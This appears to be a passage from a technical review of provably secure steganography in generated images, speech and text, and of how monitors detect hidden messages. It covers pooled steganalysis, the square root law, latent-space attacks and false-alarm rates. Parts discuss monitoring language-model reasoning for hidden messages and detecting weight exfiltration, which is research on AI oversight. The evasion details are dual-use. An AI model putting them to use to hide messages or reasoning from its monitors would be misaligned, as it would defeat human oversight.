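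A perfectly undetectable message can carry no more information than the entropy of its cover, as Filler said. The appendix of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also gives a limit for schemes whose stego distribution differs slightly from the cover distribution: the entropy of the stego distribution minus its relative entropy from the cover distribution. How much of this capacity real systems achieve has to be measured rather than proved.

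Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical steganalysis may have "little value" within Cachin's model. That follows from the proof for a monitor that has only the objects and a correct cover distribution. The monitors described so far usually have more information.

### What the proofs take for granted

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that the main limitations of their work come from the assumptions of Cachin's model. Some of these assumptions favour the sender much more than others do.

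**The sender knows the cover distribution exactly.** In the model, the recipient and the monitor know it too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call full access to the distribution "often unrealistic". Complicated distributions are hard to approximate even with modern generative models, and what counts as normal changes over time and with context. The researchers add that these changes also make the monitor's task harder. They conclude that the approach may work best where someone can model the covers accurately.

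The theorem guarantees a match with whatever distribution the sender chooses, which may not be the channel's. Suppose that one file in twenty on some channel comes from the sender's image model, and that innocent people's files are independent of each other. Five such files in a row would then occur by chance about once in 3.2 million runs of five. A sender who always uses the model produces such a run every time, even though the relative entropy between the pictures and the model is zero. In practice some innocent people send only AI pictures, so such runs would be more common than the monitor would calculate this way, but the sender's files would still not match the channel's distribution.

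*A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) argues that security based only on matching a distribution can give "a false sense of perfect protection", because it overlooks higher-level oddities in a text. Taken literally, this can't be right, since texts drawn from identical distributions contain the same oddities equally often. The criticism is fair if it concerns which distribution is matched. A fluent paragraph about horses may be typical of a language model's output but strange as a reply to a question about an invoice.

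Some kinds of output may have no agreed distribution for the sender to match. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) considers the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. To learn what innocent reasoning looks like, a monitor would need samples known to be innocent, but identifying those is the monitor's original problem. This undermines the monitor's tests at least as much as the sender's proof that a message is undetectable.

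**The two parties already share a secret key.** They have to exchange it over a secure channel first, and if they can do that, they may not need steganography for long. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) still assumes a shared key, which is the only thing the monitor doesn't know. It also requires both parties to have the model's full probabilities for each next word.

The proof also assumes that encrypted messages look exactly random. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of combining the message with a random key, which must be as long as the message and never reused. With an ordinary short key, the encrypted message looks random only to someone who can't break the cipher, so the scheme is computationally rather than perfectly secure. The scheme of Ding and colleagues is also only computationally secure, because the two parties share a short seed for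 a pseudorandom generator. The difference is unlikely to matter in practice, but calling such a system "perfectly secure" slightly overstates its security.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two people who share no secret can still exchange hidden messages that a monitor with limited computing power can't detect. In *Public-Key Steganography* (2004), von Ahn and Hopper give the first protocols for doing this. They also point out that without a shared secret, no protocol can be secure against a monitor with unlimited computing power.

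**The monitor is passive.** The model assumes that the object reaches the recipient unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that this may hold for many digital channels but is unrealistic elsewhere, and they leave noisy channels to future work. Harmsen and Pearlman warn that compression or other noise can turn an object crafted to evade a detector into one that triggers it. This can't happen if the objects carrying messages have exactly the same distribution as covers and both undergo the same noise, because their distributions remain identical. But the noise may still leave the recipient unable to read the message.

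Some proofs also cover active monitors, with limits on what the monitor may do. Hopper and colleagues define "robust" steganography, in which the monitor tries to remove hidden messages without unduly disrupting the channel. They show how far the monitor's powers must be restricted for any message to survive, and give a scheme that works within such restrictions. The scheme needs repeated access to the channel's distribution, which is possible with a model but not with a person taking photographs. In 2002 they had already called the need for such access the weakest point of all their constructions, because a person asked for several independent versions of the same email would probably not produce them.

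**The monitor examines only the object.** This assumption leaves out most of what an investigator would do. The proof covers only what the cover distribution describes. If that is the pixels of a picture, the proof doesn't cover when or why the sender posted it, or what the recipient did afterwards. Hopper and colleagues addressed part of this in 2002 by including time stamps in their definition of a channel, so that a sender has to match the timing as well. Few schemes for generative models do anything similar.

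Anwar and colleagues use the recipient's behaviour to detect messages that are perfectly secure when only the object carrying them is examined. They argue that people and machines hide messages to achieve something, so a useful message should eventually affect what the recipient does. They compare the recipient with a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability who sees the same object but doesn't know the code. The *steganographic gap* is the recipient's benefit from the object minus the sentinel's. If reading a text raised the recipient's score on some task from 40% to 70%, and the sentinel's only from 40% to 45%, the gap would be 25 percentage points, and the text would presumably contain something that only the recipient could use.

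This doesn't contradict the coupling theorem, since the monitor is using evidence that Cachin's model excludes. But the monitor must be able to watch the recipient, choose a task on which the hidden message would help, and find a comparable sentinel. A company that runs both AI agents in a conversation might be able to do all three, but a platform whose user posts a picture for one unknown reader among millions wouldn't know whom to watch.

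## Do the proofs hold for real images, sound and video?

The coupling theorem applies when the sender matches a known distribution exactly and the file reaches the recipient unchanged. In practice, computers round the model's probabilities, websites recompress images, and the recipient may run the model on a different machine. The monitor can also compare the file with what people post, which may be nothing like the model's output. Researchers have tested most of these conditions in the laboratory, mainly on images.

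### Rounding errors

A computer stores each probability to a limited number of digits, so no program can match a model's distribution perfectly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured the effect with three models: GPT-2, which writes text; WaveRNN, which produces speech; and Image Transformer, which made pictures 32 pixels wide. They hid random 80-bit strings and estimated the relative entropy between the stego objects and each model's ordinary output. With their coupling method, the relative entropy was no larger than the rounding error of the 64-bit numbers they used. It was many orders of magnitude higher with three older methods.

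A leak that small is harmless. The rounding error of a 64-bit number is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and 30 seconds of WaveRNN speech takes 720,000 steps. If every step leaked that many bits, a monitor would need about seven billion such recordings to collect one bit of evidence.

The researchers also say that 30 seconds of voicemail could hold a private message of 225 kilobytes, enough for compressed images. Their own measurements rule this out. At 0.35 bits of entropy per step, the recording's 720,000 steps contain 252,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, and no perfectly secure message can be longer than that on average. A 225-kilobyte message would need seven times as much entropy. The researchers probably meant 225 kilobits, or 28 kilobytes, which is 89% of the limit. That would still be several thousand words of plain text, but the figure is extrapolated from experiments with ten-byte messages.

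Design flaws can leak far more than rounding does. In *Breaking the Generative Steganography Trilemma*, Wang, Pang and colleagues tested the numbers that their program used to choose each word. The numbers passed all 13 standard randomness tests when the program's cryptographic randomisation was on, but failed 7 to 11 of them, depending on the settings, when it was off.

### Reading the message back

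When a model builds its output step by step, the recipient has to reconstruct every step, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Provably Secure Robust Image Steganography via Cross-Modal Error Correction* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator that builds a picture from 576 tokens, each an entry in a codebook of visual patterns. The recipient receives only pixels and must work out which tokens produced them. When the picture was undamaged, converting the pixels directly back to tokens identified 92% correctly, but the recipient could read only 106 bits of the message before there were too many errors. A long computer search for better-fitting tokens raised this to 3,803 bits. Correction data hidden in an accompanying text raised it further to 4,285 bits, or about 536 bytes.

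With many diffusion schemes, the recipient runs the image generator backwards to estimate the latent it started from. The estimate is never perfect. Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes*, lost 8.5% of messages even when they saved the pictures as PNGs, which preserve every pixel. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization*, recovered 98.8% of bits from another lossless format. Each picture carried 16,384 bits, so about 200 were wrong even without lossy compression.

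Li and colleagues partly blame rounding inside the neural network. *PSyDUCK* (Mahfuz, Torr and colleagues, 2025) measured one such effect with a model that generates faces. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory, reduced the share of data recovered from 85.1% to 80.5%. Different graphics chips can also round the same calculation differently. Few published figures reflect this, since researchers usually test on one kind of machine. Li and colleagues used a single workstation, and Bauer and colleagues used servers with the same graphics card.

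Correcting errors takes up much of the payload. Pulsar, a scheme by Jois, Beck and Kaptchuk (2023), hides data in the random noise that some diffusion models add while generating a picture. Pulsar can hide roughly 320 to 613 bytes per image, depending on the model. According to Mahfuz and colleagues, 23% of its data is wrong before correction. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* gives Pulsar's payload as 8,192 bytes, exactly one bit per pixel of a 256-by-256 picture. This is probably the capacity before error correction, and if so, only 4% to 8% of it is left for the message.

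### Compression, resizing and cropping

Bauer and colleagues used software to imitate the changes websites make to uploaded pictures, with about a hundred pictures for each kind of change. JPEG quality goes up to 100, and lower settings make files smaller but damage the picture more.

| Change to the picture | Bits recovered correctly | Complete messages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 100 | 99.9% | 76% |
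| JPEG, quality 75 | 98.9% | 40% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 96.6% | 17% |
| Width and height halved | 99.2% | 50% |
| Cropped by one pixel each way | 99.8% | 70% |
| Cropped by three pixels each way | 98.1% | 3% |

The last column matters more because the recipient checks each decrypted message against an authentication tag and discards it if any errors remain after correction. Bauer and colleagues therefore argue that the usual measure, the share of correct bits, is not meaningful for encrypted messages. They prefer the expected number of bits received, the length of the message multiplied by the chance that all of it arrives. Their best result was 2,087 bits, or 261 bytes, per unaltered picture.

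At JPEG quality 75, a message of that length would contain about 23 errors on average. The scheme can repair at most about ten, so hardly any messages would survive if the errors were spread evenly across pictures. The 40% survival rate suggests that some pictures come through almost undamaged while others have far more errors than average.

Papers that report only the share of correct bits can make a scheme look more robust than it is. Li and colleagues recovered 98.5% of bits from PNG files, 96.8% at JPEG quality 90 and 88.2% at quality 50. At quality 50, more than 1,900 of the 16,384 bits were wrong. If those errors were random, then by Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, even ideal error correction would leave less than half of the bits for the message. The improvement over their basic method also requires more computing from the recipient, who has to adjust the estimated latent in about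 a hundred rounds.

Qi and colleagues say that their messages can survive social networks, but they tested this with simulated processing on 50 pictures. After compression at JPEG quality 95, the recipient could still read about 3,900 bits. That is light compression; the image software that Bauer and colleagues used saves at quality 75 by default. With random noise instead of compression, the recipient could read 2,888 bits. The scheme also requires the sender to post a machine-written description of up to 200 tokens beside each picture. In the paper's example, a picture of a parrot has a long caption describing its yellow and blue feathers.

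Other recent work offers smaller or less specific improvements. *CIF*, a 2025 paper on extracting messages from diffusion images, reports about 2% better extraction accuracy overall than an earlier scheme, with larger gains under heavy JPEG compression. In *Towards Provably Secure and Highly Robust Generative Image Steganography*, Yuan, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that compression and noise rarely change whether the values in an image's latent are positive or negative, and used this to make messages more durable.

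Making a hidden message more durable also makes it easier to detect only if the adjustment changes the noise. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography*, argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, because adjusting a given scheme to recover messages more accurately pushes its noise further from the normal distribution. But Bauer and colleagues make their messages reliable by sending less data, and their security proof still applies. Their expected payload is about an eighth of the number of values in the latent.

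### What "provably secure" covers

Most of the proofs for diffusion schemes concern only the random noise that goes into the generator. But the sender's software turns noise into a picture in the same way as everyone else's, so if the noise has the right distribution, the pictures do too. This holds even though nobody can run the process backwards perfectly.

Good-looking pictures are much weaker evidence that a scheme is secure. Bauer and colleagues re-created an earlier scheme whose noise had the right average and spread but took only three different values. Its pictures looked normal, and the image detectors they tried found nothing. But a simple classifier run on the estimated latents identified every stego image in the test.

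The noise must also have the right distribution as a whole. Suppose a monitor examines batches of coin tosses in which the sender has written each hidden bit four times, as four heads or four tails in shuffled positions. Each toss is fair on its own, but the number of heads in a batch is always a multiple of four. With independent fair tosses, this happens about one time in four, so five such batches in a row would occur only about once in a thousand tries. Bauer and colleagues warn of the same flaw in a variant of their scheme that would set the signs of the latent's values directly. A real monitor would have more trouble detecting the pattern because it can only estimate those values.

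Tests on single images can miss a weakness of this kind. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (2025) describes an attack on a published scheme. The attack's error rate was about 48% on one image, barely better than guessing, but fell as the monitor combined more images.

The papers therefore use "provably secure" for guarantees of different scope:

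| Work | What the proof or security argument covers | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | The complete file, as the model generates it | Exact probabilities, a random key and an unaltered file |
| Jois and colleagues | The noise added during generation | That nobody can tell pseudorandom noise from real randomness |
| Bauer and colleagues | The starting noise, and therefore the complete picture | The picture's subject, the sender's behaviour and a monitor that runs the platform |
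| Li and colleagues | The conversion of encrypted bits into starting noise | That the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | The starting noise | That ordinary pictures start from the same distribution |
| Qi and colleagues | The choice of image tokens, with an earlier proof for the text | Whether people normally post such pictures with such captions |
| Mahfuz and colleagues | A simplified case in which the message affects the noise at one step | Larger payloads, which change more of the process |
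| Wang and colleagues | The choice of each token | A monitor that alters the text |

Li and colleagues' assumption about the bits may not hold once a system adds an error-correcting code, because these codes make some bits depend on others. This is true even if the original message was properly encrypted. A proof for the system without error correction would not automatically cover the version with it, which is the one people could use.

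*PSyDUCK* has the weakest guarantee in the table. Mahfuz and colleagues hid 96 bytes in pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used downloadable image model, and two detectors did no better than chance at the lowest setting. With 512 bytes, the detectors were right about 85% of the time. In a later version of the paper, Mahfuz, Channing and colleagues describe its formal security guarantees as limited.

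### What people actually post

Matching one model's output perfectly helps little if that output is unusual on the channel. The models in the experiments were mostly old or narrow. Bauer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Li and colleagues and Mahfuz and colleagues used version 2.1. Both date from 2022, and most people now use newer generators. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used tiny pictures, and their speech model read out text written by GPT-2. Qi and colleagues remark that sending such low-resolution pictures is "no longer an entirely innocent act".

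Zhu and colleagues showed that detection accuracy depends on the choice of covers. They tested five detectors on nine diffusion schemes, four of which preserve the noise distribution. When all the covers came from the same image model, every detector was right only about half the time on those four. When they replaced half the covers with real photographs, the accuracy of two detectors rose to between 73% and 74%.

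The detectors had learned to separate photographs from generated pictures rather than to find the messages, as Zhu and colleagues also concluded. Suppose half of the test pictures are AI-generated and carry messages, a quarter are AI-generated and carry none, and a quarter are photographs. A detector that flags every AI-generated picture will be right about the first and last groups and score 75%, almost exactly what the two detectors achieved. On a channel where almost everyone posts photographs, telling the two apart would be enough to draw attention to the sender, even with a perfectly secure scheme.

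Even where AI pictures are common, the number and subject of someone's posts can attract attention. *Assemblage* (Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk, 2026) describes a system that uses Pulsar to pass messages through public forums. According to a summary of the paper by Lantern, an anti-censorship project, a compressed 300-word message takes six pictures from a model that generates churches. The paper considers a Reddit forum for AI art that receives about 150 posts a day. Six churches would be 4% of a day's posts, and a monitor could look through the whole forum by hand.

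Prompts create a similar problem. *No Prompt, No Leaks* points out that if the recipient needs the sender's prompt, the sender must transmit it alongside the picture. Bauer and colleagues instead have the two parties agree in advance on a list of models, prompts and settings. Their proof holds even if the monitor has the list, since only the key is secret. But the list limits what the sender can post, so a picture may not suit the conversation.

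The experiments rarely use prompts written by real users. Bauer and colleagues took theirs from the category names of a research image collection, and Li and colleagues mostly used captions from another. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis* used prompts from DiffusionDB, which real users wrote, so its pictures are more representative of ordinary AI pictures. The choice of prompts affects how far laboratory results apply to a real forum, but it doesn't affect the security proofs, because they compare pictures made from the same prompt.

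### Speech and video

There is much less evidence for sound than for images, and very little for video. Wang and colleagues list 13 schemes or families of schemes. Their designers implemented eleven in text, six in images, four in audio and none in video. The list leaves out many diffusion schemes, so it understates the work on images. Some of the methods could in principle work in any medium, but that doesn't mean they have been tested in every medium. For example, Wang and colleagues list their own scheme under both text and images, but they evaluated it on six models that are all language models.

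For speech, the WaveRNN experiment gives a measured leak and a believable payload, but only for a file that arrives unchanged. Phone networks and messaging apps normally compress speech, which changes the individual sound values that the recipient needs. An uncompressed recording would avoid this, but 30 seconds at the usual 16 bits per sample would take up about 1.4 megabytes, and a voice message in that form might itself look unusual. The experiment also doesn't show whether the synthetic voice suits the supposed sender.

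For video, the most detailed figures come from Mahfuz and colleagues, who used a model that turns a still picture into a short clip. They report hiding 32 to 96 bytes per frame and recovering 96% to 98% of the data. An earlier method they cite hid only 2.25 bytes per frame but recovered 99.4%. Their own payload is uncertain because they list it as 32 bytes in one table and 96 in another for what appears to be the same test. At 96 bytes and 96% accuracy, about 30 bits in each frame would be wrong, so an encrypted message would need further error correction.

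Those results also depend on starting from a real photograph. When Mahfuz and colleagues started from an AI-generated picture, accuracy fell to between 65% and 73%, and some of the clips were visibly distorted. Guessing would get half the bits right, so most of the payload was lost. A fully synthetic video would therefore be a much less reliable channel than one made from a real photograph.

The detectors scored 50% to 51% on the video frames, which is close to guessing. But they were designed for still images, and Mahfuz and colleagues gave them each frame separately, so they could not have detected flicker or unnatural changes between frames. The researchers call current video steganalysis methods "underdeveloped" and leave the effect of hidden data on consistency between frames to future work.

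## How well can hidden messages be detected?

Researchers have far more experience detecting messages in altered photographs than in generated pictures. Every detector depends on a measurable difference between files that carry a hidden message and files that don't. Either a person works out in advance what a hiding method will change, or software learns the difference from examples.

### Tests designed by hand

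One of the oldest hiding methods overwrites the lowest binary digit of many of the numbers in an image file. Provos and Honeyman (2001) explain how a monitor can detect it in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*. The numbers 2 and 3 differ only in their lowest digit, as do 4 and 5, so the method can only change a number to the other member of its pair. Encrypted messages contain 0s and 1s equally often, so hiding one makes the two members of each pair about equally common. If 600 of the numbers in a picture are 2 and 400 are 3, a message that fills all 1,000 positions will leave about 500 of each.

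The test compares the count n of each even value with its pair's average, n*:

χ² = Σ (n − n*)² / n*

where the sum runs over all pairs. In the untouched picture, this pair contributes (600 − 500)²/500, or 20. If the count after hiding is 505, the pair contributes only 0.05. Most statistical tests raise the alarm when χ² is large, but this one does so when it is very small, because natural pictures rarely have such evenly matched pairs.

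For JPEG files, the monitor applies the test to the numbers that JPEG stores, which describe wave patterns in small blocks of the picture rather than individual pixels. The monitor can also test longer and longer stretches of the file to find the length of a message hidden with a program called JSteg. JSteg fills the file from the beginning, so the signs of hiding stop where the message ends.

Provos and Honeyman tried their detector on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera. It raised no false alarms and missed only 2% of the messages hidden by JSteg. It missed between 15% and 60% of messages from a second program, and about 60% from a third, which scattered its changes at random. Short messages were harder to detect than long ones. A later version of the third program preserved the counts that the detector relies on, and the detector could not find its messages.

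### Classifiers and unfamiliar pictures

A trained classifier doesn't need anyone to identify the flaw in advance. *Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the monitor collects known covers and stego objects, measures many features of each, and trains the classifier to separate the two groups. One well-known set has 274 features, such as how often neighbouring numbers in a JPEG file take particular pairs of values.

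Some of these features compare the picture with a slightly cropped copy. To make the copy, the software decompresses the picture, crops a few pixels from two sides and compresses it again. Cropping shifts the boundaries of the blocks JPEG uses, which suppresses the effects of both the earlier compression and the hidden message. The monitor can therefore use the copy to roughly estimate the original cover's statistics.

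Since 2015 researchers have also used neural networks that learn their own features. In many of these networks, the first layers remove most of the picture's visible content and leave the fine noise. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby tested two such networks on pictures 256 pixels wide in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images* (2023). Each stego picture carried about 3.3 kilobytes, or 0.4 bits per pixel. The networks classified 69% and 77% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Those scores are modest for such a large payload, especially as the networks had the advantage of training on the same hiding method, payload and kind of picture.

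A real monitor rarely has such closely matched examples. The covers a detector learned from often differ statistically from the ones it has to judge, a problem researchers call *cover-source mismatch*. *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) lists causes at every stage of making a photograph, including the sensor, the camera settings, the subject, later editing and compression. Editing and compression change the noise that detectors rely on. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024) says that detectors trained on the standard research collections fail on real-world images from unknown sources.

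A change in picture size alone can make a detector less reliable. Planolles and colleagues cropped pictures of several sizes from the same collection, so that little else differed. A network trained on pictures 1,024 pixels wide was right 70% of the time at that size but 61% of the time at 256 pixels. Another network, trained at 512 pixels, wrongly flagged 29% of pictures without hidden messages at 256 pixels and 16% at 1,024. The researchers adjusted the threshold for flagging a picture on two of the networks, but this didn't help. Training on a mixture of sizes reduced the differences but didn't remove them.

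A monitor can also train one detector on many sources, or train a separate detector for each source and use the one closest to the suspect's pictures. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes both approaches. They work only if the monitor has pictures reasonably like the suspect's. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution may be to recognise when the suspect's pictures don't match the training data and refuse to give a verdict. This would protect innocent people with unusual cameras, but the monitor would also get no verdict on anyone using such a camera to hide messages.

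According to the same survey, detectors also lose accuracy when the sender uses a different hiding method or payload from those in their training data. Commercial tools may have this problem too. *StegoAppDB* (2019), a paper about a collection of test images for forensic examiners, reports that three off-the-shelf detection packages could not reliably find messages hidden with recent methods.

### AI-generated covers

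Someone can also hide a message by altering an AI-generated picture, as they would a photograph. A detector trained on photographs would then face data very different from its training data, because the picture's fine noise didn't come from a camera. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *LOTA* that the three lowest binary digits of each colour value form different patterns in real and generated pictures. Their classifier used the noise in these digits from one small patch of each picture, and distinguished photographs from the output of eight generators with 98.9% accuracy.

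LOTA identifies AI pictures, not hidden messages, so it doesn't measure how badly a classical detector would do. But the oldest hiding methods also put their messages in the lowest digits, and many detectors concentrate on fine noise. A detector trained only on camera noise could mistake the generator's noise for a message, or miss a message within it. Planolles and colleagues found that unfamiliar picture sizes caused both kinds of error in their experiments.

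*Steganalysis in the Presence of Watermarked Images* (Le, Graf and Franz, 2013) found that a detector wrongly flagged most pictures with one kind of watermark as containing hidden messages, which made it useless on a collection that included them. A two-step classifier restored its performance. Today's AI watermarks work differently and may not have this effect, but a monitor would have to test for it before running an old detector on billions of watermarked pictures.

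Retraining on generated pictures should reduce the mismatch when the sender has altered an AI picture. It helps much less with generative steganography, where the message may leave no trace in the noise.

### Combining evidence from many files

A monitor who can't tell whether a single file hides a message can still look for a pattern across everything the sender has posted. In *pooled steganalysis*, a detector scores each file, and the monitor combines the scores into one judgement about the sender. Averaging the scores reduces their random variation but preserves a small shift caused by hidden messages.

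The best way to combine detection scores from several files depends on whether the sender spread the message evenly or concentrated it in a few of them. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, tested sets of 2 to 200 pictures. They trained a program on six ways of dividing a message, then tested it without specifying which one the sender had used. The program did better than averaging the scores and came close to a detector that was given the sender's method.

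Zakaria and colleagues assumed no cover-source mismatch. This assumption matters more for pooling than for single pictures. If a detector scores every picture from one camera slightly too high, averaging a thousand of them keeps the error and makes the monitor more confident in a false accusation.

### The square root law

Pooling limits how much a sender can safely hide with an imperfect method. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives the simplest proof, which uses a cover made of independent random bits.

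Suppose that 40% of a channel's bits are normally 1s. The sender overwrites some of the channel's bits with encrypted message bits, half of which are 1s. In a cover of 10,000 bits, the number of 1s averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of 49. Overwriting 500 bits adds about 50 more 1s, which could easily be chance.

In a cover of a million bits, the average is 400,000 1s and the standard deviation is 490. The cover is 100 times as large as the small one, but the typical chance variation is only ten times as large. Overwriting 5,000 bits adds about 500 1s, which is about as hard to detect as the change in the small cover. If the sender overwrites 50,000 bits, the same share as in the small cover, the count rises by ten standard deviations, and a monitor who just counts the 1s will catch the sender almost every time.

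In general, when a sender uses m of a cover's n elements, the trace grows in proportion to m and the chance variation in proportion to √n. By Ker's theorem, as the cover grows, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n, and every detector becomes almost useless if m grows more slowly. A cover 100 times larger can therefore safely carry only 10 times the payload if the hiding is imperfect, but 100 times if it is perfectly secure.

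*The square root law of steganographic capacity* explains that the law applies to one large file as well as to many small ones. The law also means that no fixed percentage of a cover is always safe. Böhme's 1% may have been a reasonable rule for pictures of ordinary size in 2010, but a sender who kept hiding 1% in picture after picture would eventually give a pooled detector enough evidence.

### How general is the law?

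Real pixels aren't independent, so Ker and others extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it. Ker conjectures that the law also holds for more complicated covers if distant parts have little influence on each other. The proof also requires that the hiding method change the distribution of the elements it uses, and that the secret key grow at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key, detectors can in principle do better than the law suggests.

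Some versions of the law allow a slightly larger payload. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender who safely changes about √n of n elements can convey about √n × log n bits. Increasing n from 1 million to 100 million would multiply the payload by about 13 instead of 10.

Ker reports that the detectors of the time followed the law in experiments, but Planolles and colleagues found that newer ones followed it less closely. They used the version with the logarithm to choose payloads that should have been equally detectable in pictures of different sizes. A neural network was right 69% of the time on the small pictures but only 62% on pictures with four times as many pixels. The researchers then adjusted the payloads by trial and error until another network did equally well at each size. With 16 times as many pixels, the equally detectable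 payload was nearly 12 times as large, whereas the law had predicted five times. The law is therefore a poor guide to what a particular network will detect in an ordinary picture, although these results don't refute the theorem, which concerns the best possible detector and very large covers.

Researchers also disagree about which hiding methods the law covers. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, say the law holds for any method. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, call the law's assumptions "fairly restrictive" and cite models in which the safe payload grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover. They attribute the disagreement to different ideas of what counts as a realistic method.

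Messages can be hidden in the noise of a communication line. When everyone knows exactly how noisy the line is, the amount a sender can safely hide grows with the square root of the transmission's length. When people know only a range for the noise, it can grow in direct proportion to the length. A sender may therefore be able to hide much more from a monitor who is unsure what normal traffic looks like.

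El-Arsh and colleagues' claim is too broad, because a perfectly secure method leaves no traces that could accumulate. Defenders of the square root law mostly accept this but doubt that anyone can achieve perfect security with real media. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) says no one is likely ever to achieve it for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the source perfectly.

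Generative models only partly remove that objection. A sender can know a model's distribution almost exactly, and if the channel's innocent files come from the same model in the same way, the amount of data the sender can safely hide can grow in proportion to the number of files. If the generated pictures differ from what the sender would normally post, each one adds a little evidence of hidden messages. As with the random bits, the number of pictures with hidden messages that the sender can safely mix into ordinary posts then grows only with the square root of the total number of pictures.

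### Testing the latent instead of the picture

The attack in *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* exploits a flaw in how a published scheme fills the latent of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Detectors that examined only the finished pictures had failed to find the scheme's messages.

The latent contains 16,384 numbers, which the software normally draws at random from a standard normal distribution. An ordinary latent's distance from the origin (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) averages about 128, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The scheme disguises the individual numbers well, but its latents are always exactly 128 from the origin, and this lack of variation reveals the scheme.

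The monitor has to estimate the latent, and errors in the estimate hide most of the difference. The variance of the estimated distance was 5.50 for plain pictures and 4.91 for stego pictures. The monitor can therefore learn almost nothing from a single distance, but the distances from many stego pictures cluster a little more tightly.

The experiment made one plain and one stego picture from each of 20,000 prompts. The error rate is the average of the false-alarm rate and the share of stego batches missed, so random guessing gives 50%.

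| Diffusion steps | Error on one picture | Error on a batch of 10 | Error on a batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| 50 | 46.4% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

More steps made the estimate of the latent more accurate, which helped the monitor. Not knowing the prompt seemed to make little difference. An error rate of 30% is far too high to justify accusing anyone, but larger batches would reduce it. A standard approximation for comparing two variances closely reproduces the measured errors of 45% and 34%. It predicts an error of about 22% for the 366 pictures that account A posted in the earlier example. Reducing the error to 5% would take about 1,700 pictures.

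Those estimates assume that either every picture in the batch carries a message or none does. The monitor must also know which scheme to look for and have examples of its output. The paper includes a fix for the scheme, and the test does no better than guessing against the fixed version.

### What a failed classifier proves

Bauer and colleagues tested their own scheme with four classifiers, using 10,000 stego pictures and 10,000 plain ones from the same model. One classifier used CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI, and the other three were networks designed for steganalysis, which normally learn by comparing a stego picture with its original. Generated pictures have no original, so the researchers paired each stego picture with one made from the same latent without a message. All four classifiers scored between 49.7% and 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

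The result looks reassuring for the sender until one sees how similar classifiers did on schemes with known flaws:

| Scheme | Classifiers that examined pictures | Tests that examined estimated latents |
|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues' own scheme | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| The earlier scheme they re-created, with three-valued latents | Found nothing | Identified every stego picture |
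| The scheme with latents at a fixed distance | Found nothing | 34.0% error on batches of 100 |

A classifier's score alone doesn't show whether it failed because there was nothing to find, because it looked in the wrong place, or because it was trained on too few examples.

Testing latents doesn't guarantee that a monitor will find the flaw either. Bauer and colleagues' latent classifier counted how many values fell into each of ten ranges, which exposed a latent with only three different values. The classifier would probably miss the fixed-distance flaw, because the individual values look normal and only their combination is wrong. The best evidence for Bauer and colleagues' scheme is therefore the proof, which covers every feasible test on the latents, including those nobody has tried.

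A classifier that scores close to 50% can also still be slightly better than guessing. Suppose it is right 50.6% of the time on both plain and stego pictures, and its mistakes are independent. A monitor would need about 19,000 pictures from one sender to reduce the error for that sender to 5%. At one picture a day, that would take more than 50 years, so such a small advantage would matter only for an account that posts in bulk.

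### The false-alarm problem

Even an excellent detector struggles when hidden messages are rare. Take the 3 billion images a week that people make with OpenAI's tools, and assume that one in a million hides something. Nobody knows the real share. On that assumption, 3,000 of the images carry messages. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of innocent images would produce:

- 2,700 true alerts (90% of 3,000)
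- about 30 million false alerts (1% of almost 3 billion)

Only about one alert in 11,000 would point to a real hidden message. If checking an alert took one minute, a week's alerts would keep 12,500 people busy full-time. The monitor usually can't confirm a message just by looking at the pictures, and needs the key or some other evidence about the sender.

For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Planolles and colleagues used 3,000 covers in each test, which is enough to measure a rate of 16% or 29% but far too few to measure one in a million. To measure a rate that low, a monitor would need many millions of pictures that resemble those on the channel and are known to contain no hidden message. *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, by Levecque, Klein and colleagues, describes a method that first fixes a very small false-alarm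 rate and then tries to catch as many stego images as possible, but it is designed for JPEGs saved at the highest quality setting.

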